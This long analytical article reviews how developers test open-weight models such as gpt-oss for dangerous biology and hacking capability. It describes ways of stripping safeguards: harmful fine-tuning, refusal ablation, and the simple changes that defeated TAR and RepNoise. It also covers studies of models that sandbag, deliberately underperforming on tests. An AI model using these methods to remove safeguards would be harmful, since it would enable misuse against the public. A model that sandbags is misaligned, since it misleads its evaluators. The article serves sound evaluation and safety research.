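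The researchers give several reasons for the small improvement. Most of the gains in biology had come from removing refusals and adding a browser, and neither helped much in the hacking tests. The original gpt-oss never refused in those tests. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing found something useful for the task only 4% of the time. The researchers used another model to classify the attempts, so these percentages depend on its accuracy.

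Most of the failures were in what the researchers call general agentic capability, the ability to carry out a long task with tools, and had little to do with security knowledge. The model misunderstood the time limits on its tools or spent too long on slow commands. It made formatting errors when calling tools, neglected the hints it received on the ranges, and abandoned promising approaches too early. Sometimes it gave up and guessed. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for agentic capability, so the researchers weren't surprised that hacking practice added little.

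This diagnosis is plausible, but it comes from looking at failed attempts rather than from an experiment. A direct test would correct the general faults, for instance with outside software that manages time and tool calls, and then check whether training the model on hacking started to help. If the diagnosis is right, the low scores are less reassuring than if gpt-oss lacked the security knowledge, because an attacker could make progress by building better software around the model, without collecting any hacking data.

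### Other attempts to raise the scores

The researchers also tried to improve the hacking results without further reinforcement learning. They collected successful attempts by an early version of o3 at hacking challenges and used them for supervised fine-tuning of gpt-oss, but this didn't help. One possible reason was that o3's writing style differed too much from gpt-oss's, so they had gpt-oss reword every message before training on it, which didn't help either.

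In another experiment, OpenAI had the model propose several possible next commands at each step and choose the best one, which produced only minor gains. None of the methods OpenAI tried improved the score by more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to the level of o3.

In biology, Wallace and colleagues tried consensus, where the model answers a question many times and the most common answer counts. They report that increasing the number of answers did not improve the tacit knowledge score. Consensus helps only on questions where the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

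A hacker has another option, which is to repeat an exploit until it works. The researchers estimated how many attempts this would take by fitting a curve to their professional-challenge scores:

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here *p* is the inferred success rate of a single attempt, and α describes how closely the attempts resemble one another, with 1 meaning they are independent. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones, because the model keeps failing in the same ways. The fitted curve reaches 75% on the professional challenges after 367 attempts.

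The researchers call this a naive estimate. If the curve rests on the 16 runs per challenge mentioned in the model card, 367 attempts is more than twenty times the number measured. The formula also assumes that the model would solve every challenge given enough attempts. If some are too hard for it, the true curve will level off, possibly before it reaches 75%.

An attacker may not need a score as high as 75%. By the same formula, a 50% score would take at most about 184 attempts, and fewer if the attempts are correlated. The researchers point out that a well-resourced group looking for flaws in open-source code can run hundreds of attempts on its own machines without anyone noticing. Someone attacking a live system would risk being caught long before making that many attempts.

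### The comparison with o4-mini

OpenAI argued that filtering had not kept gpt-oss weak in biology because it performed about as well in that field as o4-mini, which had seen much more biology data. This comparison works only if o4-mini is a good stand-in for a version of gpt-oss trained on unfiltered data. It is a reasonably good one on scientific reasoning, since OpenAI reported that o4-mini scored 81.4% on GPQA Diamond and gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1%. The models are less closely matched on factual recall. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 23.4% correctly without browsing and gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8%, also without browsing.

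gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini in biology even though it recalled fewer facts in general. One explanation is that the filter removed little relevant material. Another is that the biology tests depend more on reasoning than on stored knowledge, and so would miss much of the filter's effect. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because the researchers note that many harmful capabilities come from combining world knowledge rather than from reasoning.

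A cleaner experiment would compare two models that differed only in the filter. At full size, this would require paying for a second pre-training run, but a developer could learn a good deal from two much smaller models.

### Limits OpenAI acknowledged

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the experiment and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues originally wrote in their paper's abstract that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they instead wrote that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release "is limited". Both abstracts report the same comparisons, but the newer wording is more useful to outside readers because it makes a claim about risk that they could dispute, rather than only recording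 what the company did with the results.

The researchers acknowledge that a better attack might have got more out of the model. Their hacking data covered cryptography well but had no examples of real zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Finding such flaws is among the most valuable things a hacking model could do. The model might also have done better with software that tracked progress and divided the work into parts, which agents in several earlier studies used. Specialised security programs or a combination of several models might also have helped.

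OpenAI is also cautious about what the scores mean. gpt-oss ranks differently against other models and human experts from test to test. Some confidence intervals are several percentage points wide, especially in the hacking tests. The scores also leave out things an attacker would care about, such as how often a model makes up facts and how easy it is to run or fine-tune.

In the model card, OpenAI describes the biology tests as measuring the upper bound of what gpt-oss-120b can do, under maximum elicitation. For the capture-the-flag results, it gives a standing caveat that they are likely "lower bounds on model capability", because better software around the model or better elicitation could raise them substantially. The caveat is sensible, but a worst-case estimate needs an upper bound, so these results can't establish that a determined attacker would stay below the threshold.

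## Judging whether the fine-tuning was strong enough

If a model solves a hard problem in a fair test, it has the ability to solve it, however the evaluator brought that ability out. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have used too little data, poor training settings or the wrong tools. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence than a low one, but developers who want to publish a model's weights nearly always rely on low scores.

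An evaluator who tries several attacks learns the highest capability *C* that any of them reached. If real attackers could use the same methods and others besides, then

$$\max_{a\,\in\,\text{tried}} C(\theta+\Delta\theta_a)\ \le\ \max_{a\,\in\,\text{possible}} C(\theta+\Delta\theta_a)$$

The release decision depends on what the model can do, which nobody can measure directly. The evaluator reports the best result from the attacks tried, which is only a lower bound, even if every attack failed. The evaluator therefore has to show that more effort would have changed little. The most useful evidence on how to show this comes from experiments in which researchers knew beforehand that the model had the ability they were trying to elicit.

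### What prompting misses

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight "unlearning" methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model for each method and added one published by another team, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five changed only the prompt, while the other six tampered with the model itself by disturbing its internal activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

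The researchers measured knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test where guessing scores about 25%. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the original model and for the best version from three of the unlearning methods.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70 | 75 | 71 |
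| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |

Tampering recovered 40 of the 44 percentage points lost to representation rerouting, but an evaluator who tried only prompts would have concluded that the method had removed the knowledge. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 updates and 128 examples, and a single update raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

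Che and colleagues also tested whether an evaluator could use fine-tuning to gauge the risk from prompt attacks that nobody had tried yet. They ran two versions of harmful fine-tuning on each model, one changing all the weights and the other using LoRA, and took whichever worked better. The better version matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a private prompt attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

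Harmful fine-tuning gives a cautious but imprecise estimate of what prompting could achieve. Gentler changes, such as deleting weights or fine-tuning on harmless text, tracked the success of prompt attacks more closely. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that predicted the worst prompt attack raised the correlation modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83.

The 64 out of 65 result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models descend from one small Llama model and most are closely related to seven others. On the original model, which had nothing to recover, the best prompt attack beat the best tampering attack by four points.

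Che and colleagues compare tampering tests to designing a building for loads greater than it will ever carry. The comparison works for a hosted model whose users can only write prompts, because fine-tuning goes beyond anything they can do. But people who download an open-weight model can fine-tune it themselves, so the same test has no safety margin. If an evaluator stops after 16 updates, the test doesn't show what an attacker could do with more.

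### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out abilities that a model has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied when this happens in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. They used the model's score with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

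One good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability on tasks with long written answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because the model learns less from a single letter than from a full solution and can memorise it more easily.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered a great deal. When the researchers fine-tuned the locked model on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, it became better than Llama 7B but often remained far below its own hidden level, however many demonstrations they added. They point out that this weakens the conclusions one can draw from tests like Anthropic's test of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

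Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade answers. In programming, it recovered most of the hidden ability, but only when the locked model was already good enough to succeed occasionally. In mathematics, the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely found a correct solution, so training had little to reinforce. This is a serious problem for dangerous-capability tests, where the hardest tasks are often ones that a model never completes. If reinforcement learning makes no progress on such a task, the model may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but never have produced a success for training to reinforce.

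These models were small by current standards and had a simple artificial lock. In a separate toy experiment, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it afterwards. The researchers caution that their method tests only whether an evaluator can recover abilities that the right prompt would reveal, not how much an attacker could add with tools or extensive training.

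Later experiments have mostly confirmed that good demonstrations work, and have shown that other methods easily fail. A model sandbags when it performs below its true ability in a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify which ones did. The second team classified only two of the five correctly, even after it could train the models. But training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored every sandbagging model to full performance.

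Anti-refusal training didn't restore the sandbagged performance, and neither did demonstrations of tasks on which the models had not been sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that training on one locked subject usually unlocked others, but training on a subject that wasn't locked did little. An evaluator therefore needs good examples of the dangerous task, or at least of a task the model treats the same way.

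This matters for developers who only remove refusals. Taylor and colleagues suggest that anti-refusal training aimed only at explicit refusals could accidentally produce a model that answers every question, but some of them badly. Its refusal rate would be zero, and its low score would look like a lack of knowledge. In their experiment, the demonstration sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was deliberately underperforming. This doesn't affect a release decision, since an attacker gets the higher score either way.

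### When one attack fails and another works

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) shows how a negative result about a method can be wrong. Hofstätter and colleagues reported in 2025 that steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs, failed to recover hidden abilities. Le and colleagues used a different form of steering, in which they measured an internal quantity while the model answered honestly, then set it to that value when the model was sandbagging. Across eleven password-locked models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. It also recovered 94% and 99% on two of the models Hofstätter and colleagues had published, but only 44% on a third.

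The earlier method seems to have failed because the lock has a threshold. In one small Qwen model, accuracy stayed at the sandbagging level until the researchers had moved the quantity about 61% of the way to its honest value, and then rose sharply. An evaluator who slowly strengthened the attack and stopped halfway would have seen no change in accuracy, and might reasonably have concluded that a stronger attack would not help.

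The new method failed in turn on models protected by circuit-breaking (also called representation rerouting), a defence that fine-tuning had largely undone in the experiments by Che and colleagues. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports a similar reversal between prompting and fine-tuning. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that each method reached on two versions of a Mistral model. The fine-tuning figures are averages over five runs, shown with the spread between runs.

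| Type of lock | Five worked examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning all the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Password | 57.8 | 28.2 ± 17.1 |
| Circuit-breaking | 26.8 | 58.4 ± 2.3 |

An evaluator who relied on either method alone would have badly underestimated one of the models. Other teams have unlocked password-locked models by fine-tuning, so the low figure of 28.2% probably has more to do with the training data or settings than with the lock. Results also varied so much between runs that a single run could have been very misleading. An attacker can train five versions and keep the best one, so the average understates the danger.

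### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Refusal and ignorance can both produce a low score, so it helps to measure them separately. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, describe software that does this before and after removing a model's safeguards. The toolkit measures accuracy on WMDP and the rate at which the model complies with a separate set of openly harmful requests. It multiplies the two to estimate what Dombrowski and colleagues call effective dangerous capability:

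$$E = \text{accuracy}\times\text{compliance},\qquad \text{safety gap}=E_{\text{after}}-E_{\text{before}}$$

Suppose that a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning, it answers 68% correctly and complies with 95%. Then

$$E_{\text{before}}=0.70\times0.05=0.035,\qquad E_{\text{after}}=0.68\times0.95=0.646$$

and the safety gap is about 0.61. The model has lost a little knowledge but answers 19 times as many harmful requests.

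The toolkit keeps refusals out of the accuracy figure. For each multiple-choice question, it takes the letter from A to D to which the model assigns the highest probability, so it gets an answer even if the model would have refused.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The next table shows the products of their published biology figures for models fine-tuned on 51 harmful examples. The gaps are calculated from the unrounded products.

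| Model | Before | After | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

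Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. That is broadly right, but the gap doesn't widen with every increase in size. It narrows between the 8B and 70B Llama models because the original 70B model already complied with 18% of the requests, and it is slightly smaller for the 72B Qwen model than for the 32B one.

The "after" column is more useful than the gap for a release decision, because a model that never refused anything would have a gap of about zero however dangerous its capabilities were. The gap is better understood as the amount of danger that a test of the released version would miss.

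Fine-tuning made the smallest Qwen model less dangerous by this measure, because it reduced both accuracy and compliance. An attacker who got that result would go back to the original model, so an evaluator should report the highest score from any version, including the unmodified one.

The researchers also tried refusal ablation, which finds a pattern in the model's activations associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it, without any training. On Llama 3.1 8B, ablation raised compliance to 98% and *E* to 0.73, compared with 73% and 0.53 for fine-tuning on the harmful examples. Fine-tuning also did more damage, lowering the score for the quality of the model's answers to harmless trivia questions from 93% to 70%, while ablation left it at 92%. Accuracy on WMDP hardly changed in either case, so a developer who checked for damage only with multiple-choice questions would have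 missed it.

The product of the two averages may not match how often the model answers harmful questions correctly, because the toolkit measures knowledge on harmless questions and compliance on harmful ones, and doesn't check whether the harmful answers are correct. Even if both rates applied to the same questions, the product would equal the share of answers that were both compliant and correct only if compliance and correctness were unrelated. If both rates were 50%, the product would be 25%, but the true share could be anything from zero to 50%. The possible range is much narrower when compliance is close to 100%. In the worked example, the true share after fine-tuning would be between 63% and 68%.

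The larger doubt is whether multiple-choice accuracy is a good measure of a model's ability to give someone usable help. A model that knew nothing and complied with everything would score about 0.25 by guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may overestimate the danger if models are worse at harmful questions than at harmless ones. The measure may also underestimate the danger, because the toolkit removes refusals without training the model in biology or giving it tools. The average counts every question equally, although an attacker might depend on a few difficult steps.

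### What to look for in a developer's report

Casper and colleagues write that evaluators have no standard procedure for testing models under tampering, and that existing toolkits don't cover the full range of attacks. Readers therefore have to judge a low score by the developer's account of how it was obtained.

The report should distinguish tasks the model refused from tasks it was unable to do. The developer needs to measure the refusal rate after the anti-refusal training, but a model can also answer and still perform below its ability. The developer can check for this by training the model on a few expert demonstrations of the test task, then testing it on different questions. The developer should also confirm, with both written-answer and multiple-choice tests, that removing refusals hasn't damaged the model's general abilities.

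The developer should say how many training settings it tried, how many times it repeated each one and how much the results varied. It should report results for the best version, but choose that version using a separate test, because choosing by score on the final test would let luck inflate the result. Wallace and colleagues did this in their hacking experiment. They used Cybench, a public set of challenges, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional challenges for the final test.

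The developer should plot scores against the amount of training and the number of attempts. If a curve is still rising at the end, the developer stopped too early. A flat curve is more reassuring, but it may only mean that one method or data source can't raise scores any further, as happened with the demonstrations from Llama 7B. The developer should then try something substantially different, such as better demonstrations or another kind of attack.

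A developer could also test its own evaluators. One group would hide a known ability in a copy of the model behind a password, and a second group, without the password, would try to recover it using the same procedure as the real evaluation. If the second group failed, a low score from that procedure would be very weak evidence that the real model lacks an ability. Success would be only partly reassuring, because an ability hidden artificially may be easier to recover than one limited by whatever constrains the real model.

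Contaminated tests cause the opposite error by raising scores. An inflated score is the safer mistake for the model under test, but in a comparison model it can make a new release look weak. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so WMDP could no longer fairly test the resulting model. They also trained it on LAB-Bench's cloning scenarios but tested it on the protocol questions, which makes direct overlap between training and test material less likely.

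Including some tests from outside the company also helps. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average, though it had clearly trailed o3 on OpenAI's two protocol tests. The gap between the two models therefore depends partly on the tests used.

Finally, the tools should be current, and the developer should report when it used them. The finding that steering didn't work stood for about 18 months before Le and colleagues overturned much of it. Because the weights of gpt-oss are public, anyone with tests comparable to OpenAI's internal ones can repeat its experiment with newer methods. A single higher score on a clean test would show that OpenAI had underestimated the model. Further failures to beat OpenAI's score would add confidence in its estimate mainly if the attacks differed from those OpenAI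 had tried.

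## Testing safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

OpenAI defended the release of gpt-oss by arguing that the model stayed below High capability even after the company had fine-tuned it for harmful tasks. An attacker's ability to remove safeguards matters less if the model lacks dangerous abilities. But a developer can't use this argument for a model that reaches High capability after such fine-tuning. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating one of its hosted models, ChatGPT agent, as High capability in biology, according to Wallace and colleagues. To publish the weights of a model that capable, a developer would have to argue instead that a safeguard built into the weights prevents attackers from using the capability.

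This second claim is harder to support. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the attack onerous. A claim that a safeguard is durable is therefore a claim about cost. In the notation used earlier, the cheapest successful attack costs

$$B=\min\{\text{cost}(a)\;:\;C(\theta+\Delta\theta_a)\ge T\}$$

and the developer has to show that *B* is more than realistic attackers can spend. An attack that succeeds for 100 dollars proves that *B* is at most 100 dollars. A failed attack doesn't put a floor under *B*, for the same reason that a low capability score is only a lower bound.

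### Training a model to resist retraining

One approach is to rehearse the attack during training. The best-known example is Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe its two stages. (Qi also led the 2023 study that removed refusals with ten examples.)

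The first stage is a form of unlearning. The developer trains the model on text from a hazardous field until its internal activations on that text resemble random numbers, while also training it on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities. This gives little protection on its own because, according to Casper and colleagues, a few dozen steps of fine-tuning typically undo unlearning.

In the second stage, the developer repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack on the model, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well next time. The procedure looks for weights that minimise

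$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}\big[L_{\text{attack}}(\theta+\Delta\theta_a)\big]+\beta\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here *A* is the set of rehearsed attacks. The first loss is high when the attacked model handles hazardous text confidently, and the second is high when the unattacked model does badly on ordinary text. α and β set the balance between the two losses. Because an attack consists of many updates, it is hard to calculate exactly how a change to θ would affect the outcome. As an approximation, TAR finds the change that would make the attacked model worse and applies it to the original weights.

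The weakness of this approach is that the developer chooses *A*. Casper and colleagues note that each method of this kind has used only a narrow class of attacks in training, and suggest that training against more varied attacks might give broader protection.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests with 28 attacks. Another defence from 2024, RepNoise, pushes a model's activations on harmful requests towards random noise at every layer. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

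### Small changes that reversed the results

Qi and colleagues retested both defences on the models the developers had released, mostly using the kinds of attack the developers said the defences could resist.

Qi and colleagues first added randomness by shuffling the training examples, which the original tests had fed to the model in a fixed order, and running each attack five times. Two of the attacks on TAR had failed completely in Tamirisa and colleagues' original tests, and a third had raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to about 45%, where guessing scores 25%. In the new tests, the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, close to the undefended Llama model's score. The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so Tamirisa and colleagues had reported their results accurately, but a single run had made the defence look much stronger than it was.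 RepNoise had the same problem. At two of the three learning rates tested, the best run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

When Qi and colleagues replaced the training software from TAR's inventors with a widely used public version, the attacks generally became more reliable. They also found that in the attacks that failed, the first few updates to the weights were extremely large and seemed to damage the model. A slightly different training schedule avoided this and consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. TAR may therefore have worked partly by making fine-tuning unstable, which an experienced engineer would notice and try to correct.

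The researchers raised the WMDP score of TAR's first released version from chance to above 45% without fine-tuning it. They put the questions in Llama 3's normal chat format instead of WMDP's standard format and read the model's full written answers. A second version fixed this fault but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether the defences had removed any knowledge. Removed knowledge shouldn't return after training on unrelated material. But fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored harmful answers in the RepNoise model, and fine-tuning the TAR model on text it was meant to retain largely restored its score on WMDP. Both defences seem to have hidden the knowledge rather than erased it.

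The pattern extends beyond these two defences. Casper and colleagues report that inventors often describe resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while tests by other teams found that the best post-training methods resist several hundred training steps. The gap is somewhat smaller than it sounds because each step can use many examples. For instance, 300 steps with 64 examples each use 19,200 examples. In 2026, Casper and colleagues found that researchers had tested many defences only against fixed or narrow attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav reported the same problem that year in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

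### Keeping the knowledge out of the weights

Filtering pre-training data is a different approach. If the developer removes documents about a hazardous subject before training, the model never learns the subject, and an attacker has to teach it from scratch instead of recovering knowledge already in the weights.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To build their filters, they had another model extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on potentially hazardous biology. The strong filter removed any document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pre-training and 9.36% in a final phase on more specialised text. The weak filter was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it passed the flagged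 documents to a small classifier, which removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, which would cost less than 6,000 dollars at 2 dollars per processor-hour.

The researchers compared the filtered models with an unfiltered model and with two versions of the unfiltered model that they had protected after training, one with circuit-breaking and the other with both circuit-breaking and latent adversarial training. Latent adversarial training involves disturbing the model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and then training the model against that behaviour.

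They measured knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, but first had to revise the test because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. One revised version dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, leaving 868. The other, with 1,076 questions, had the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives.

The main attack was about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, or two passes through 24,453 documents. The researchers ran it four times, twice changing all the weights and twice using LoRA. By their account, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing post-training defences. Filtering caused no visible loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing biology knowledge, though it quickly defeated circuit-breaking. TAR and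 RepNoise had failed a similar test.

Before any fine-tuning, circuit-breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions. An attack on the filtered models' internal activations raised their multiple-choice scores. The same attack failed when the models had to rate each answer separately, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught them general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

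They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents to contain false information, and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

### What happens when the attacker supplies the information

The filter failed most clearly when the prompt contained the hazardous information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with Claude's help, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and asked them with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. A model that knows little about a subject can still use information in its prompt, and an attacker can give it documents or a search tool.

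Adding circuit-breaking to the filtered models prevented this by disrupting their processing of the hazardous text, even when the prompt contained the answer. But no defence worked when the researchers fine-tuned the model before supplying the summary.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could use it without the model. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search for technical information better than novices do, so a model ignorant of a field may also search it less well. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

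The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $70 to $140 at $2 to $4 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand more. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be data. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly hazardous material might be harder to assemble.

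That seems plausible, but their experiment didn't measure it. The simulated attacker started with the documents, so the 10,000 steps measure only computing, which is the cheap part of the attack. Not every attacker would have to pay for the data either, since one group could publish its dataset or a model trained on it.

The same documents also supplied the filter's list of terms and the attacker's training material, and the test covers the same subjects. This helped both the filter and the attacker, so it is hard to tell which way the overlap biased the result. Either way, the experiment gives little information about hazardous knowledge outside the subjects in WMDP.

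### Why filtering seemed to do little for gpt-oss

OpenAI's filtered gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained on more biology data. This result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the two experiments differed in several important ways.

The most obvious difference is how much data the developers removed. OpenAI reused filters it had built for GPT-4o and removed only part of several biology datasets, so the remaining documents may have covered many of the same facts as the removed ones. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed many harmless documents to avoid missing hazardous ones.

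They also compared filtered and unfiltered models of the same design, which OpenAI did not.

The choice of test may also matter. WMDP mostly measures recall of facts, which filtering removes, whereas OpenAI's two protocol tests include the protocol in the question. Those tests are closer to the condition in which O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the relevant text and the models did well.

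gpt-oss-120b is far larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance* and was trained to reason at length before answering. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. They also say a model might work out dangerous information from harmless documents that pass a filter. If so, filtering that works for a small model could fail for a large one.

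It isn't possible to say which of these differences mattered most. Casper and colleagues suggest that success may depend on how a developer implements the filter, but model cards often omit how much data the developer removed. A developer therefore has to test its own filter rather than cite *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that the filter works.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. In studies that removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs no specialised knowledge to be rude or agree to a harmful request, while technical facts come from a small number of documents that a filter can find. Hacking may be difficult to filter even though it is technical, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this as an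 open question.

### What a credible durability claim states

Qi and colleagues advise developers to narrow their claims and offer the ratings for burglar-resistant safes as a model. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood 15 minutes of attack by an expert using a limited set of common tools. Buyers can tell from the rating how much protection to expect, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody can open the safe.

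A developer should name the attacks it tested, including the kinds of training data and the methods of changing the weights. If it tested only fine-tuning, it should claim resistance only to fine-tuning. It should also say whether the attacker could add documents or tools, since filtering failed in that case. For each attack, it should give the budget in steps and tokens, and the cost of computing and of obtaining the data.

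The developer should repeat each attack and report the worst result. Even if an attack fails five times in a row, its success rate per run could still be as high as about 45%, at 95% confidence. Averaging across different attacks can also hide a failure. Only two of the 28 attacks in the original TAR tests used LoRA, and these two largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% accuracy and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 28%. The defence would appear to work, but an attacker could choose one of the two attacks that succeeded. *Deep Ignorance* also reports averages over its four fine-tuning runs, so its best attack did better than its headline curves show.

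People who know how the defence works should design at least some of the attacks specifically against it. Qi and colleagues found the weakness in TAR's early training steps by studying the defence, after tests with a long list of standard settings had mostly failed to expose it. Outsiders are well placed to do this because they have no stake in the defence succeeding. O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models they had built themselves, but they also released them, so other teams can try stronger attacks.

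The developer also has to report how the safeguard affects the model's usefulness to ordinary users. Casper and colleagues note that methods that survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency. The tests should include harmless questions from the protected field, where the damage is most likely, and check whether the model still refuses other harmful requests. Qi and colleagues found that TAR made its model more likely to answer some requests that the original Llama would have refused.

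By these standards, *Deep Ignorance* supports the fairly narrow claim that, on average, small models with filtered training data resisted about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on one set of biology documents, as long as the attacker didn't also put the answers in the prompt.

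## Comparing results with existing models and with risk thresholds

Since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard in the weights, the decision to publish them depends mainly on what the fine-tuned model can do. To inform that decision, a score of 28% on a laboratory test has to be compared with an existing model's score or a risk threshold, and the choice of comparison can change the outcome.

OpenAI made two comparisons for gpt-oss. It asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High capability, which concerns absolute risk (the danger a model poses regardless of what else is available). It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology, which concerns marginal risk (the danger a release adds to what already exists). The answers can differ, because a model above the threshold may add no risk if several existing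 models are equally capable. A model with no close rivals may also add a good deal of risk while remaining far below the threshold.

Wallace and colleagues say they gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer can't meaningfully intervene once the weights are public. But that is at least as good a reason to worry about absolute risk, since the developer can't reverse a mistake about absolute risk either.

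### The argument from marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of intentional misuse compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search. Google had relied on an informal version of this idea when it released Gemma. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a high-level consensus had emerged by January 2025 in favour of evaluating the risks of openness in this way.

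Applied to a single release, the argument has four premises:

1. Attackers can already get a certain amount of help from existing models and other tools.
2. They will keep that help whether or not the developer publishes the new model.
3. The new model, even after adversarial fine-tuning, would help them only slightly more.
4. Existing defences will work about as well against people who use the new model.

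If all four hold, publishing the model adds little risk.

The first premise is often easy to support. Kapoor and colleagues note that language models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. The second premise is reasonable when the existing tool is a search engine or another open-weight model, but weaker when it is a hosted model, because the host can improve its filters, ban users or withdraw the model.

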